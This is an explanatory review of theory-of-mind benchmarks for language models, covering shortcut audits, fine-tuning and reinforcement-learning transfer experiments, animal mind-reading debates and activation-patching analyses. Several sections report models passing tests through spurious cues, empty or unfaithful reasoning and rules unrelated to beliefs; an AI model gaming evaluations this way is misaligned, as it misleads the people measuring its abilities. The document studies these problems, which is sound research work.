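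The second check looks for surface features that go with the right answer, such as an option's length or how many words it shares with the story. For each feature Z and the correctness label Y, Zhong and colleagues calculate the mutual information, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) log [p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y))]

They divide this by the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about Y without the feature, so that 0 means the feature is useless for predicting the answer and 1 means it completely determines the answer. They then average the scores for all features and flag the dataset if the average is 0.15 or more.

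Suppose a test has two options per question, each equally likely to be right, and the longer one is right 80% of the time. Our uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit before we look at the lengths and −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.722 bits, afterwards. The feature's score is the difference, 0.278, which is well above the threshold. But if the researchers also measure one feature unrelated to the answer, the average score falls to 0.139, and the test passes.

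| How often the longer option is right | Score for length alone | Averaged with one useless feature | Averaged with three useless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.070 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.266 | 0.133 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The more features the researchers measure, the stronger a cue has to be before they notice it. Reporting the highest score along with the average would solve this. The first check might still catch the cue, since "choose the longer option" beats guessing by 30 points, but only if the language model generates that rule.

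Scoring features one at a time also misses cues that work only in combination. In the toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, the stars were in two diagonally opposite corners and the moons in the other two. Knowing only whether a shape is at the top, or only whether it is on the right, doesn't help identify it. Each feature would therefore score 0, although the two together always identify the shape.

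### The four flagged datasets

The audit flagged Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM. It passed OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. Zhong and colleagues list the most successful rules for ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM.

| Dataset | Question | Rule | Accuracy where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Which room? | Name the only room, or the most prominent one | 98% |
| ExploreToM | Which container? | Name the last one mentioned | 72% |
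| ToMi | Contains "really" or "now" | Name the last container | 100% |
| ToMi | Contains "beginning" | Name the first container | 98% |
| FANToM | Does this person know? | Yes, if the name appears in the conversation | 85% |
| FANToM | A factual question with two options | Reject the option that includes "does not provide" | 100% |

Together, the two ExploreToM rules get 87% of the whole dataset right, and the two ToMi rules get 75%. However, the ToMi rules answer questions that aren't about beliefs. If a story ends with an apple in the drawer, "drawer" is the right answer to "Where is the apple really?", and a reader who gives it has followed the story rather than exploited a spurious cue. Questions like this can check whether a model has understood the events, so it isn't a flaw that a simple rule solves them. The 75% is therefore little evidence about ToMi's belief questions, which should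 be scored separately. The FANToM rule for factual questions does use a spurious cue, a phrase in the wrong option that a model could spot without reading the conversation, but those questions aren't about beliefs either.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions are prone to shortcuts if a test-taker only has to keep track of where things are and who was present. They found questions about intentions more robust. All four datasets that passed go beyond this kind of tracking in some way.

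### What small models can learn from a test

Soubki and Rambow looked for shortcuts without trying to identify them. They argue that researchers who write tests for machines should check for patterns that only a machine would exploit, because a person reading the questions may never notice them. They reviewed 16 studies that introduced theory-of-mind tests, and fewer than half included this check. In five of the studies, a model beat people on at least one measure, though one of these, SimpleToM, had no human score, so Soubki and Rambow guessed it. None of these five studies included the check.

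This pattern doesn't show that the missing checks caused the high scores. Researchers who worry about shortcuts may also write harder questions.

Soubki and Rambow therefore experimented with three old, small language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base, each with between 110 million and 248 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on part of a dataset and tested them on the rest. They chose two datasets on which large models had seemed to match or beat people, and two on which they had not.

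| Dataset | Had a model seemed to beat people? | Questions | Average accuracy of the small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Yes | What a character knows | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Yes | Whether an action was reasonable | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Yes | What the character will do | 96.6% |
| BigToM | Yes | Story leaves out the initial belief | 96.7% |
| BigToM | Yes | Story states the initial belief | 92.8% |
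| Common-ToM | No | All | 61.3% |
| FANToM | No | Yes or no | 65.8% |
| FANToM | No | Multiple choice | 49.3% |

For SimpleToM, Soubki and Rambow kept all the questions about one scenario together, so no model could get a test question right by remembering its scenario from training. It is hard to believe that BERT acquired a general understanding of other minds from a few thousand short questions. More likely, the questions in SimpleToM and BigToM are so alike that a model can learn a pattern from some and apply it to the others. The experiment doesn't reveal the pattern, and Soubki and Rambow accept that the two datasets might simply be easier. (What large models do on SimpleToM, where knowing what a character believes and predicting the character's behaviour come apart, is a separate matter.)

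### Why the audits disagree about FANToM

Zhong and colleagues flagged FANToM as prone to shortcuts, but Soubki and Rambow's small models barely beat chance on it. Both results can be right, because a rule can do well on one kind of question and still fail the test under its intended scoring.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built the *FANToM* dataset from 256 conversations in which people leave and return. In one, Anna tells Sabrina how she stayed motivated through hard workouts before Gina comes back. The questions concern what Gina missed, and Kim and colleagues made the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, to catch models that merely match words. They also ask about the same information in up to six ways. A model must say what Gina believes, list everyone who knows the answer, and say yes or no to whether each person knows it.

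The rule that someone knows the answer if their name appears in the conversation correctly gives "yes" for Sabrina and Anna. It wrongly gives "yes" for Gina, whose name appears when she returns. Gina is the only one of the three whose knowledge differs from the reader's. The rule's 85% average presumably reflects how many of the people asked about did hear the information. Kim and colleagues' strictest scores count a set only if every answer in it is right, so the rule would get no credit for this set.

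In the FANToM paper's training experiment, a larger version of Flan-T5 fine-tuned on the benchmark chose the right belief from two options 93.4% of the time, close to the human score of 93.8%. But it answered every type of question correctly in only 53.7% of the question sets, compared with 87.5% for people. The model had learned to answer one kind of question without learning to give consistent answers about who knew what.

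This also means that Soubki and Rambow's low scores don't show that FANToM is free of spurious cues. A bigger model from the same family learned to answer the two-option question that theirs failed. They also limited each input to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas FANToM's full conversations average about 540 words. If they used the full conversations, the end was often cut off. They say that a high score from a small model is a warning that a dataset may contain spurious cues, but that a low score doesn't rule them out.

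### Tests of bookkeeping

A test can lack construct validity without containing a shortcut. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* that models fail some theory-of-mind tests because they lose track of events, and that they would do well if something else tracked the events for them.

PDDL-Mind is a system named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing actions and their effects. A language model first translates the opening scene into a list of facts, such as that Mary is in the bathroom, and then translates the story into a list of actions. An ordinary program goes through the actions in order, skips any that are impossible, and updates the facts, including what each character has seen or heard. Finally, the language model answers the question using the program's record.

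The table compares GPT-4o's scores when it is given different amounts of help. Two of the datasets, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, are among the four that passed Zhong and colleagues' audit.

| What GPT-4o works from | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Its own list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| The list and the program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
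| People, for comparison | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

(The first FANToM score covers a slightly different mix of questions.)

With the record, GPT-4o did better than people on MMToM-QA and came within five points of them on MuMA-ToM. The comparison for FANToM is too generous to the model because Yi and colleagues compare its average over single questions with 87.5%, which in Kim and colleagues' results is the share of whole sets that people got entirely right. People scored between 90.6% and 93.8% on individual question types.

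Shortcuts make a model look better at theory of mind than it is, but this problem makes it look worse. A model that could reason well about beliefs might still fail a question about a long story because it forgot which cupboard somebody had opened. On MMToM-QA, the record raised GPT-4o's score on questions about goals from 43.5% to 85.7%, but on questions about beliefs only from 85.3% to 91.0%. One might have expected the opposite, because Zhong and colleagues regard questions about intentions as needing the most reasoning beyond tracking.

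Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining errors, 20 from each of those two datasets, and judged that 27 involved wrong reasoning from a correct record. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and closes the door. GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for the chips, though somebody who wanted them would presumably have taken them.

These datasets may still be substantial tests of theory of mind, because the program's record lists what each character has seen and heard, and working that out is a large part of the Sally-Anne task. Pi and colleagues made the same point about the transparent container. The researchers also wrote the program's rules. When GPT-4o had to invent its own, it scored lower on all three datasets than when it had only a list of actions. PDDL-Mind shows which part of the task GPT-4o does badly, but whether that part belongs to theory of mind depends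 on how broadly one defines the term.

### Whether a model uses the rule

Even if a rule solves a test, a particular model may not follow it. On Hi-ToM, GPT-4 didn't follow the rule about departures, because it scored about 59% and the rule scores 95%. GPT-4o also scored at least 10 points below the best rules on the four flagged datasets. He et al. found that GPT-4 gave the same answer to a second-order question as to the first-order question about the same story 72.4% of the time, though the right answers matched in only 30.9% of cases. GPT-4 seems to have often answered the simpler first-order question instead.

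The doubt is greater for a model that scores as well as the rule. To resolve it, a researcher needs questions where the rule gives the wrong answer, such as the one about Cleo, Ben and Ana. If the model answers "drawer", it isn't following the rule about the outermost character. The audit helps because it gives the researcher a precise rule to design such questions around, whereas Ullman had to guess at the shortcut.

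High scores from small fine-tuned models are even weaker evidence about how a large model passes. BERT could learn SimpleToM's regularities from thousands of its questions. A large model tested zero-shot, meaning without training on the task or worked examples, could not have done so unless the questions were in its training data or it had picked up the same pattern elsewhere. An easy test can also be valid. The Sally-Anne test can work well for three-year-olds even though most adults would get nearly every question right.

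Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, and they accept that datasets that passed their audit may still contain others. They also knew of no dataset with questions above second order that was free of serious shortcuts, so the most deeply nested beliefs are the hardest to test.

In a footnote, they add that the shortcuts are not a serious flaw in datasets designed mainly for evaluation, but become a problem when developers train on those datasets, because models can then learn the rule instead of the reasoning. That distinction holds only if developers keep evaluation datasets out of training. All four flagged datasets are public, and researchers have already trained models on several of them.

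## Training on social tests that contain shortcuts

If a developer trains a model on public theory-of-mind questions, testing it on more questions of the same kind won't show whether it has learned the reasoning or a shortcut. A transfer test might, because it uses a different dataset, where the reasoning should still help but the shortcut should not. Several teams have run transfer tests with ExploreToM, one of the four datasets that Zhong and colleagues flagged in their audit.

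### How ExploreToM finds hard stories

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for stories a chosen model gets wrong. A language model first suggests a setting, with characters, rooms, objects and containers. The program then builds a plot from a fixed list of actions, such as leaving a room, moving an object or telling somebody something. Each action comes with rules for updating what every character believes. If Beth salts an apple while Charles is out, the program records that Beth knows this and Charles doesn't. It uses these records to write questions and work out the answers itself. Characters can also watch in secret, or miss an event because they are looking at a phone.

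There are far too many possible plots to try them all, so the program uses A* search, a standard method that extends the most promising partial solution first. It gives each partial story s a score, where lower is better:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions about the story so far that the target model answers correctly. The program estimates h(s) by adding random endings to the story and taking 0.1 times the share that break the user's requirements, such as the number of characters. Suppose the model gets 40% of the questions right for one partial story and 70% for another, and 20% of the random endings fail for each. The stories score 0.42 and 0.72, so the program continues the first. Once a plot is finished, a language model can rewrite it as a more natural narrative.

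In December 2024, GPT-4o scored 9% on its hardest set of stories, in which objects move between containers and rooms. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on its own hardest set, which includes secret watchers and distracted characters. Because the program kept the stories that the model failed, these scores show that the search works but don't estimate how often either model misjudges beliefs. On a random sample of questions from all the stories built to defeat it, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%.

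Many of the failures had little to do with beliefs. Some questions have the same answer whichever character they are about, so a reader only has to follow events. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answers depend on the character. This is consistent with Yi and colleagues' finding that models lose track of events.

Sclar and colleagues also used the stories as training data. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 examples and tested it on five other datasets.

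| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The two big gains are on ToMi and Hi-ToM, both of which the audit later flagged. The gain on OpenToM, which passed the audit, is much smaller. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on FANToM to the length of its conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens, while their training texts had at most 300.

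### High scores that did not transfer

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of training. One was supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make the correct answers to a set of questions more probable. Their fine-tuning examples included answers but no reasoning.

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes several responses to each question, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses in each group more likely, including any reasoning before the answer.

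Two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), were trained on ExploreToM using supervised fine-tuning and two versions of reinforcement learning, one where the model reasons before answering and one where it only answers. The models were then tested on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM.

| Training | 3B on ExploreToM | 3B on Hi-ToM | 7B on ExploreToM | 7B on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
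| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement, answers only | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every kind of training raised the ExploreToM score by at least 32 points and lowered the Hi-ToM score by 6 to 10.

The ExploreToM scores would also mislead anyone choosing a training method. On ExploreToM, the 7B model scored highest after answers-only reinforcement learning and lowest after reinforcement learning with reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues trained the same model on OpenToM, the order was reversed: 89.1% with reasoning, 83.1% with supervised training and 78.7% with answers only. The benefit of a larger model was also missing from the ExploreToM scores. On OpenToM, the 7B model beat the 3B model by about six points under both supervised training and reinforcement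 learning with reasoning. On ExploreToM, the two sizes did about equally well, with the 3B model slightly ahead under supervised training.

However, the scores behind the reversed ranking on ExploreToM differ by only 1.8 points. All the trained models scored close to the maximum, and a test that is too easy hides differences between test-takers whether or not it has a shortcut. It is safer to conclude that ExploreToM scores can't be used to rank the methods or the model sizes. The models also learned slightly more than the rules that the audit found, which reach at most 91%.

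Zhong and colleagues had language models rate the written reasoning out of 10. Training on ExploreToM cut the rating for logical consistency from 4.5 to 1.0, while the rating for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. They explain that the trained model needed only a few words to reach an answer, so it had no opportunity to invent facts. The rating for logic may likewise be low more because the model left out reasoning than because it reasoned badly.

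### Training on stories that passed the audit

The stories in *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) have two main characters. One moves an object, and the other may or may not see this. Both have likes and dislikes, and the questions cover how the second character would feel about the move and where each character thinks the object is.

After training on OpenToM, the supervised model and the one trained by reinforcement learning with reasoning both averaged 95% on first-order questions. They differed on questions about feelings and on second-order questions, where the supervised model scored 77.3% and the other scored 87.7%. Zhong and colleagues then ran several tests of what the 7B model had learned.

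| Test after training on OpenToM | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household stories, as in training | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Stories moved to a hospital, museum or airport | 46.3% | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Second-order questions, after training only on first-order ones | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Stories with a decisive detail changed | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
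| ToMATO, a set of conversations | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The new settings don't change the logic of each story, so a model that has learned the principle should do about as well as before. The model trained with reasoning lost less than a point, while the supervised model lost seven. A similar experiment trained models on videos set in apartments and tested them on videos set in places like ancient Egypt and outer space. The supervised model lost 7.3 points on average, and the model trained with reasoning lost 2.4.

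The changed details are counterfactual edits, which alter a word or two, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changes. Each edited story forms a matched pair with its original. The supervised model got 16.9% of the original stories and 34.0% of the edited ones wrong. At most 50.9% of pairs could therefore contain an error, so the model got both stories right in at least 49.1% of pairs. For the model trained with reasoning, the minimum is 70.4%. Zhong and colleagues report a version of this minimum, though they had the pairs and could have counted the exact figure.

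The transfer to other datasets is weaker evidence. The gain on ToMATO is only 2.9 points. The gain on ExploreToM is larger, but a model can score well there without reasoning about beliefs.

These results also don't show that reinforcement learning beats supervised training in general. Zhong and colleagues trained the supervised models without worked reasoning because it is expensive to collect. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between the two methods when training five sizes of Qwen2.5 on four datasets. Reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning averaged 67.0%, and supervised training on answers alone averaged 66.7%. On OpenToM, supervised training did better at four of the five sizes. But the study used only the OpenToM questions about whether the object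 is still in its original place, which are among those where Zhong and colleagues found little or no advantage for reinforcement learning.

### Whether small models learn a general skill

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach theory of mind to small models. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and a program that writes Hi-ToM stories. They held out fourth-order questions for testing. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rose from 23.8% to 85.8% on these questions. It also did much better on ToMi, which was not in its training data.

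The model's reasoning did not improve to match its scores. In one published example, the model copied the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions into the space for its reasoning, then gave the right answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score while its responses became 88% shorter. Supervised training on answers alone usually matched or beat reinforcement learning, and Lu and colleagues concluded that such tests may not require step-by-step reasoning about mental states.

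A 7B model did keep writing out its reasoning. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, its score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% if they first removed the concluding sentence. They take this as a sign that the reasoning contains something reusable. But in their published example, the right container already appears several times before the conclusion, so GPT-4o-mini may have just picked it out from there.

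Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model on seven combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. The model's scores rose on the datasets it was trained on. On OpenToM, which they left out of training, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised the score on those questions from 27.0% to 91.5%, but the same model scored 40.9% when asked to list who knew something in FANToM's conversations, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

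The two studies' results are compatible. Lu and colleagues tested on data that closely resembled the training data, since ToMi and Hi-ToM use similar templates. Sarangi and Salam tested on different kinds of stories and questions and found no gain. The small models seem to have learned something that helps only on tests similar to the ones they were trained on.

Sarangi and Salam also trained models on Hi-ToM questions of particular depths. The untrained model did worse on deeply nested questions, as people would. After training, it did better on deeply nested questions than on shallower ones, even when the training had not included the deepest questions.

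| Depth of question | Untrained | Trained on depths 1 to 3 | Trained on depth 4 only | Always the object's place at the first departure (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% | 35.0% | 39% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 61% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 78% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 94.2% | 85.8% | 90% |

The last column suggests an explanation. In single-round Hi-ToM stories, the answer is where the object was when the first of the characters *named in the question* left. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so it has an 80% chance of including the first one to leave, compared with 20% for a first-order question. The right answer is therefore the object's earliest location more often in higher-order questions.

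A program could exploit this without reading the question by always answering with where the object was when the first of the five characters left. The percentages in the table assume that each character has an even chance of moving the object, that the object never returns to an earlier place, and that nobody makes false claims.

The model trained only on fourth-order questions scores within nine points of this program at every depth. It may have learned to favour the earliest place, which would explain why it did so badly on the simplest questions. The real test has longer stories, though, so the similar scores only suggest this. The model trained on depths 1 to 3 scores higher than the program at every depth, so it must have learned something better, perhaps the rule about who left first among those named.

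One possible remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on 700 difficult social questions. Rewarding only right answers lowered its Hi-ToM score from 56.2% to 52.8%, but adding rewards for the order, content and length of its reasoning raised the score to 65.8%. An 8B model's score rose from 55.0% to 62.3% even with the answer-only reward, and to 70.8% with all the rewards.

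### What a fall on Hi-ToM shows

Zhong and colleagues interpret the fall on Hi-ToM as harm from learning shortcuts. But Hi-ToM also has a shortcut, and they say using it gives a score of 95%. A model should therefore do well on Hi-ToM whether it reasons about beliefs or uses the shortcut. A higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned to reason about beliefs, and a lower one may only mean that patterns learned from ExploreToM give the wrong answers on Hi-ToM.

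The studies found effects in opposite directions. Sarangi and Salam's model fell from 44.4% to 37.1% on Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM, much like Zhong and colleagues' models, while Sclar and colleagues' model rose from 30% to 59%. Sclar and colleagues used a different model family and 79,700 training examples, compared with Sarangi and Salam's 900. They also selected stories to include more differences in belief, because most randomly generated stories had none. Any of these three factors might explain the rise, and no experiment has separated their effects.

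In single-round stories, Sarangi and Salam's model did worse after training, but not as badly as if it had simply carried over ExploreToM's rule of naming the last container. Under the same assumptions as before, a program that always named the object's final place would get about 39% of first-order and 8% of fourth-order questions right. The model scored 59.2% and 22.5%.

OpenToM is a better test of transfer because the audit found no shortcut in it. The same ExploreToM-trained model scored 60.0% on OpenToM, compared with 59.2% before training. This is good evidence that the training taught the model nothing useful for OpenToM, but not that the training damaged an existing ability.

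### Causal cues and spurious cues

Zhong and colleagues credit the success of reinforcement learning with reasoning to "anchor cues", the few sentences in a story that determine the answer. They measured attention, or how heavily the model weights each part of its input as it produces each word. Three PhD students marked the decisive sentences in 100 stories. In 89% of the stories, all the marked sentences were among the three that received the most attention.

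This differs from the reliance on cues that the training was meant to avoid only if the cue is causal, meaning that changing it would change the right answer. A model's attention to a cue can't establish that the cue is causal, since the model could attend just as closely to a spurious one.

One of Xu and colleagues' stories shows the difference between causal and spurious cues. Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. She is considerate, so she moves a rubber duck into her backpack to keep it away from him, and he sees her do it. The question is how Sam feels about this. His liking for ducks and Amy's action are causal cues, while her kindness and intention are spurious because he can't see them.

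| Change to the story | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Sam hates rubber ducks | Yes |
| Amy leaves the duck where it is | Yes |
| Amy is selfish but does the same thing | No |

Xu and colleagues tried to make the spurious cues useless by randomly varying whether the character who moves the object is right about what the other character likes. As a result, a considerate character sometimes does something unwelcome, as Amy does. The researchers also rewrote 17.8% of the draft stories to remove wording that gave answers away.

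Zhong and colleagues' counterfactual edits resemble the first row of the table. They are better evidence than the attention scores, but a model could also do well on them by changing its answer whenever the story changes. To rule this out, researchers also need edits like the one in the last row. Wu and colleagues did something similar by adding irrelevant facts to 40 stories, and the model they had rewarded only for answers did worst. However, they chose stories that their fully trained model had already answered correctly, which biased the comparison in its favor.

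A model's explanation doesn't reliably show which cues it used. Oh and colleagues rewarded models for writing an if-then rule before each answer, which raised the average score to 74.2%. The reward didn't depend on whether the rule was true or whether the model used it. In one story, Tanya checks an app's code and finds no errors, and a colleague brings in donuts. The smallest model wrote that if Tanya notices the donuts, she believes the code has no errors.

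Even a model that uses only causal cues may not be reasoning about anyone's mind. It could answer "negative" whenever one person loves an object and another takes it away. That rule uses the right facts about Sam and the duck and ignores Amy's character, but it would fail if Sam had asked Amy to carry the duck home.

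## Beliefs, photographs and code compared inside a model

Researchers who study animal minds have argued that ordinary behavioural tests cannot distinguish an animal that reasons about minds from one that follows rules about what it can observe, such as rules based on perceptual access. Researchers who study language models face the same difficulty, but they can also look inside the model.

### A rule for every experiment

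*Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) discusses experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one compete for food that an experimenter hides in one of two cups. The subordinate sees where the food goes, but the dominant sees it hidden only in some trials. The subordinate approaches the food more often when the dominant did not see where it went.

The subordinate may work out what the dominant knows, or it may follow a rule of staying away from the food if the dominant was there and facing it when it was hidden. In a control condition, one dominant watched the food being hidden and a different one then came in to compete. Subordinates were more willing to approach, but the rule predicts this too, because the newcomer had not been there.

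A chimpanzee can't see what another knows, so it must infer it from something observable, such as which way the other was facing. Any explanation in which the chimpanzee infers a mental state from a cue and then predicts behavior from that state therefore has an alternative, in which it predicts the same behavior directly from the cue. The philosopher Robert Lurz, quoted in *Nonhuman Mindreading*, calls this the logical problem. According to *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought it affected every research design then in use with apes, monkeys, dolphins and corvids.

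In *There is no special problem of mindreading in nonhuman animals*, Halina replies that this is a version of the theoretician's dilemma, a general sceptical problem. Any theory about something unobservable, such as electrons, could in principle be replaced by a list of rules linking one observation to another. Halina concludes that psychologists can have evidence of mind-reading in animals without first solving the problem. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which explanation is true of a particular chimpanzee.

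### Barriers that look the same

Povinelli and Vonk suggested a test that avoids this problem, adapted from one by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket and a blue bucket over her head and finds that she can see through only the blue one. She then begs for food from two people, one in each bucket. If she chooses the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how people in such buckets usually behave, because she has never seen anyone wear one.

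In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2019 with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first spent a few minutes with a white barrier, which was see-through up close for half of them and opaque for the other half. The two kinds of barrier looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video, in which an actor sees an object go into a box and hides behind the barrier. Somebody moves the object to a second box, then takes it away. The actor returns and reaches between the boxes for six seconds.

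Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque spent more of this time looking at the first box, where the actor should falsely believe the object was. The others showed no reliable preference. Both groups saw the same video, so nothing in it can explain the difference. But the evidence is modest, because only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the reach, and the groups did not differ in where they looked first. An earlier experiment with blindfolds found a similar pattern in 18-month-old infants. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) found that pet dogs remembered which of two tunnels had a transparent screen, but did not use this to judge what a person could see.

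Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, argue that a cue rule also explains the apes' success. An ape may learn that one barrier leaves a clear line to the things behind it, then apply a rule it already knows about how agents with a clear line behave. They compare the barrier to an empty picture frame turned edge-on. An ape that had seen the frame from the front would know that it doesn't block anything, even without a concept of seeing. Kano and colleagues accept that their results do not exclude this rule.

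Lurz's proposals use barriers that change how things look. One, described in American Scientist, involves yellow bananas, orange fake bananas and a red translucent barrier that makes the real ones look orange. Line of sight alone would not be enough to predict how the bananas look from behind the barrier. Still, each new design only makes the cue rule more elaborate. Researchers cannot swap one chimpanzee's intermediate thoughts for another's to see what changes, but they can do something close to this with a language model.

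### Patching one head at a time

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, considered three explanations for how models pass false-belief tasks: they have memorised the usual story, they have a mechanism specific to beliefs, or they use a more general mechanism.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The main model in the study, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, for a total of 1,920 heads. The heads' functions emerge in training and are not assigned by the model's developers.

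The researchers used activation patching to find out what a head does. They ran the model on one prompt and saved the head's output at the last token. Then they ran the model on a second prompt, replaced the head's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the head carries a property that differs between the prompts, the answer should change accordingly.

They measured the movement in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Let t be the right answer to the second prompt and c the answer one would expect if the head carries the property. With L for logits before the patch and L′ for logits after it, the head's score is

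s = [L′(c) − L′(t)] − [L(c) − L(t)]

Suppose the logits for t and c are 12 and 8 before the patch, and 11 and 10 after it. The logit for c minus the logit for t rises from −4 to −1, so the score is 3. t is still more likely than c, but the odds of c against t have risen about twentyfold.

### Matched stories, photographs and programs

In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matched story, Alice sees Bob move it. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck. Sahin and colleagues say Alice's belief has diverged from the world when it stays the same after the world changes.

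In these two stories, the right answer changes along with the divergence. The researchers also swapped the locations to separate the answer from the divergence. The table shows an example of each kind of pair.

| What differs | First prompt | Second prompt | Expected answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees the move: Elm | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move: Elm | Juniper |
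| Answer only | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses the move: Juniper | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move: Elm | Juniper |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees the move: Juniper | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move: Elm | Juniper |

In the first row, "Elm" is the right answer to both prompts, so a head that carried only the answer would leave the model's answer unchanged. A head that carries the information that Alice is up to date should push the model towards "Juniper", which is wrong for both prompts.

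The photograph stories use the same trucks and streets but don't involve beliefs. Someone photographs the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. The third version is a short Python program that changes one item in a list called `a` from `'R'` to `'S'`. If the program first made a copy with `b = a.copy()`, then `b` still contains `'R'`. If it wrote `b = a` instead, then `b` is another name for the same list and now contains `'S'`. The copy corresponds to Alice's outdated belief, and the second name to her updated one.

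### Two groups of heads

Changing only the divergence in the belief stories mainly involved attention heads in layers 29 to 35, while changing only the answer involved heads in layers 36 to 46. The two groups shared just five heads. In the other model, Gemma-2-27B-it, the divergence heads were again in earlier layers than the answer heads.

When both properties changed, their effects roughly added up. For each head, the researchers added its scores from the divergence-only and answer-only pairs and compared the sum with its score when both changed. The correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for divergence scores alone and 0.72 for answer scores alone. Only a few dozen heads had reliable effects, so those heads largely determine the correlation. The plain sum also isn't the best predictor for the belief stories, because the best one multiplies the answer scores by 0.79. Each patch replaced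 a single head, so the fit doesn't show that these two groups of heads would be enough to produce the answer by themselves.

The divergence heads were much the same in all three domains. With negative scores set to zero, the full sets of 1,920 scores had correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.90 between beliefs and code. Shared wording can't explain this, since beliefs correlated more strongly with code than with photographs, even though the photograph stories reuse the belief stories' trucks and streets and the programs don't.

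Similar scores could come from different signals, so Sahin and colleagues tested whether the signal from one domain would work in another. For 22 of the heads that responded to divergence in beliefs, they calculated the difference between the head's average output on diverged prompts and on up-to-date prompts. This difference is a direction in the space of possible outputs. They then added the direction from one domain to the heads' outputs in another, using the target domain to set its size. The table shows how far this shifted the model towards the other answer, beyond the effect of a random direction of equal size. Each value is a share of the shift produced by the target domain's own direction.

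| Direction taken from | Effect on belief answers | Effect on photograph answers | Effect on code answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

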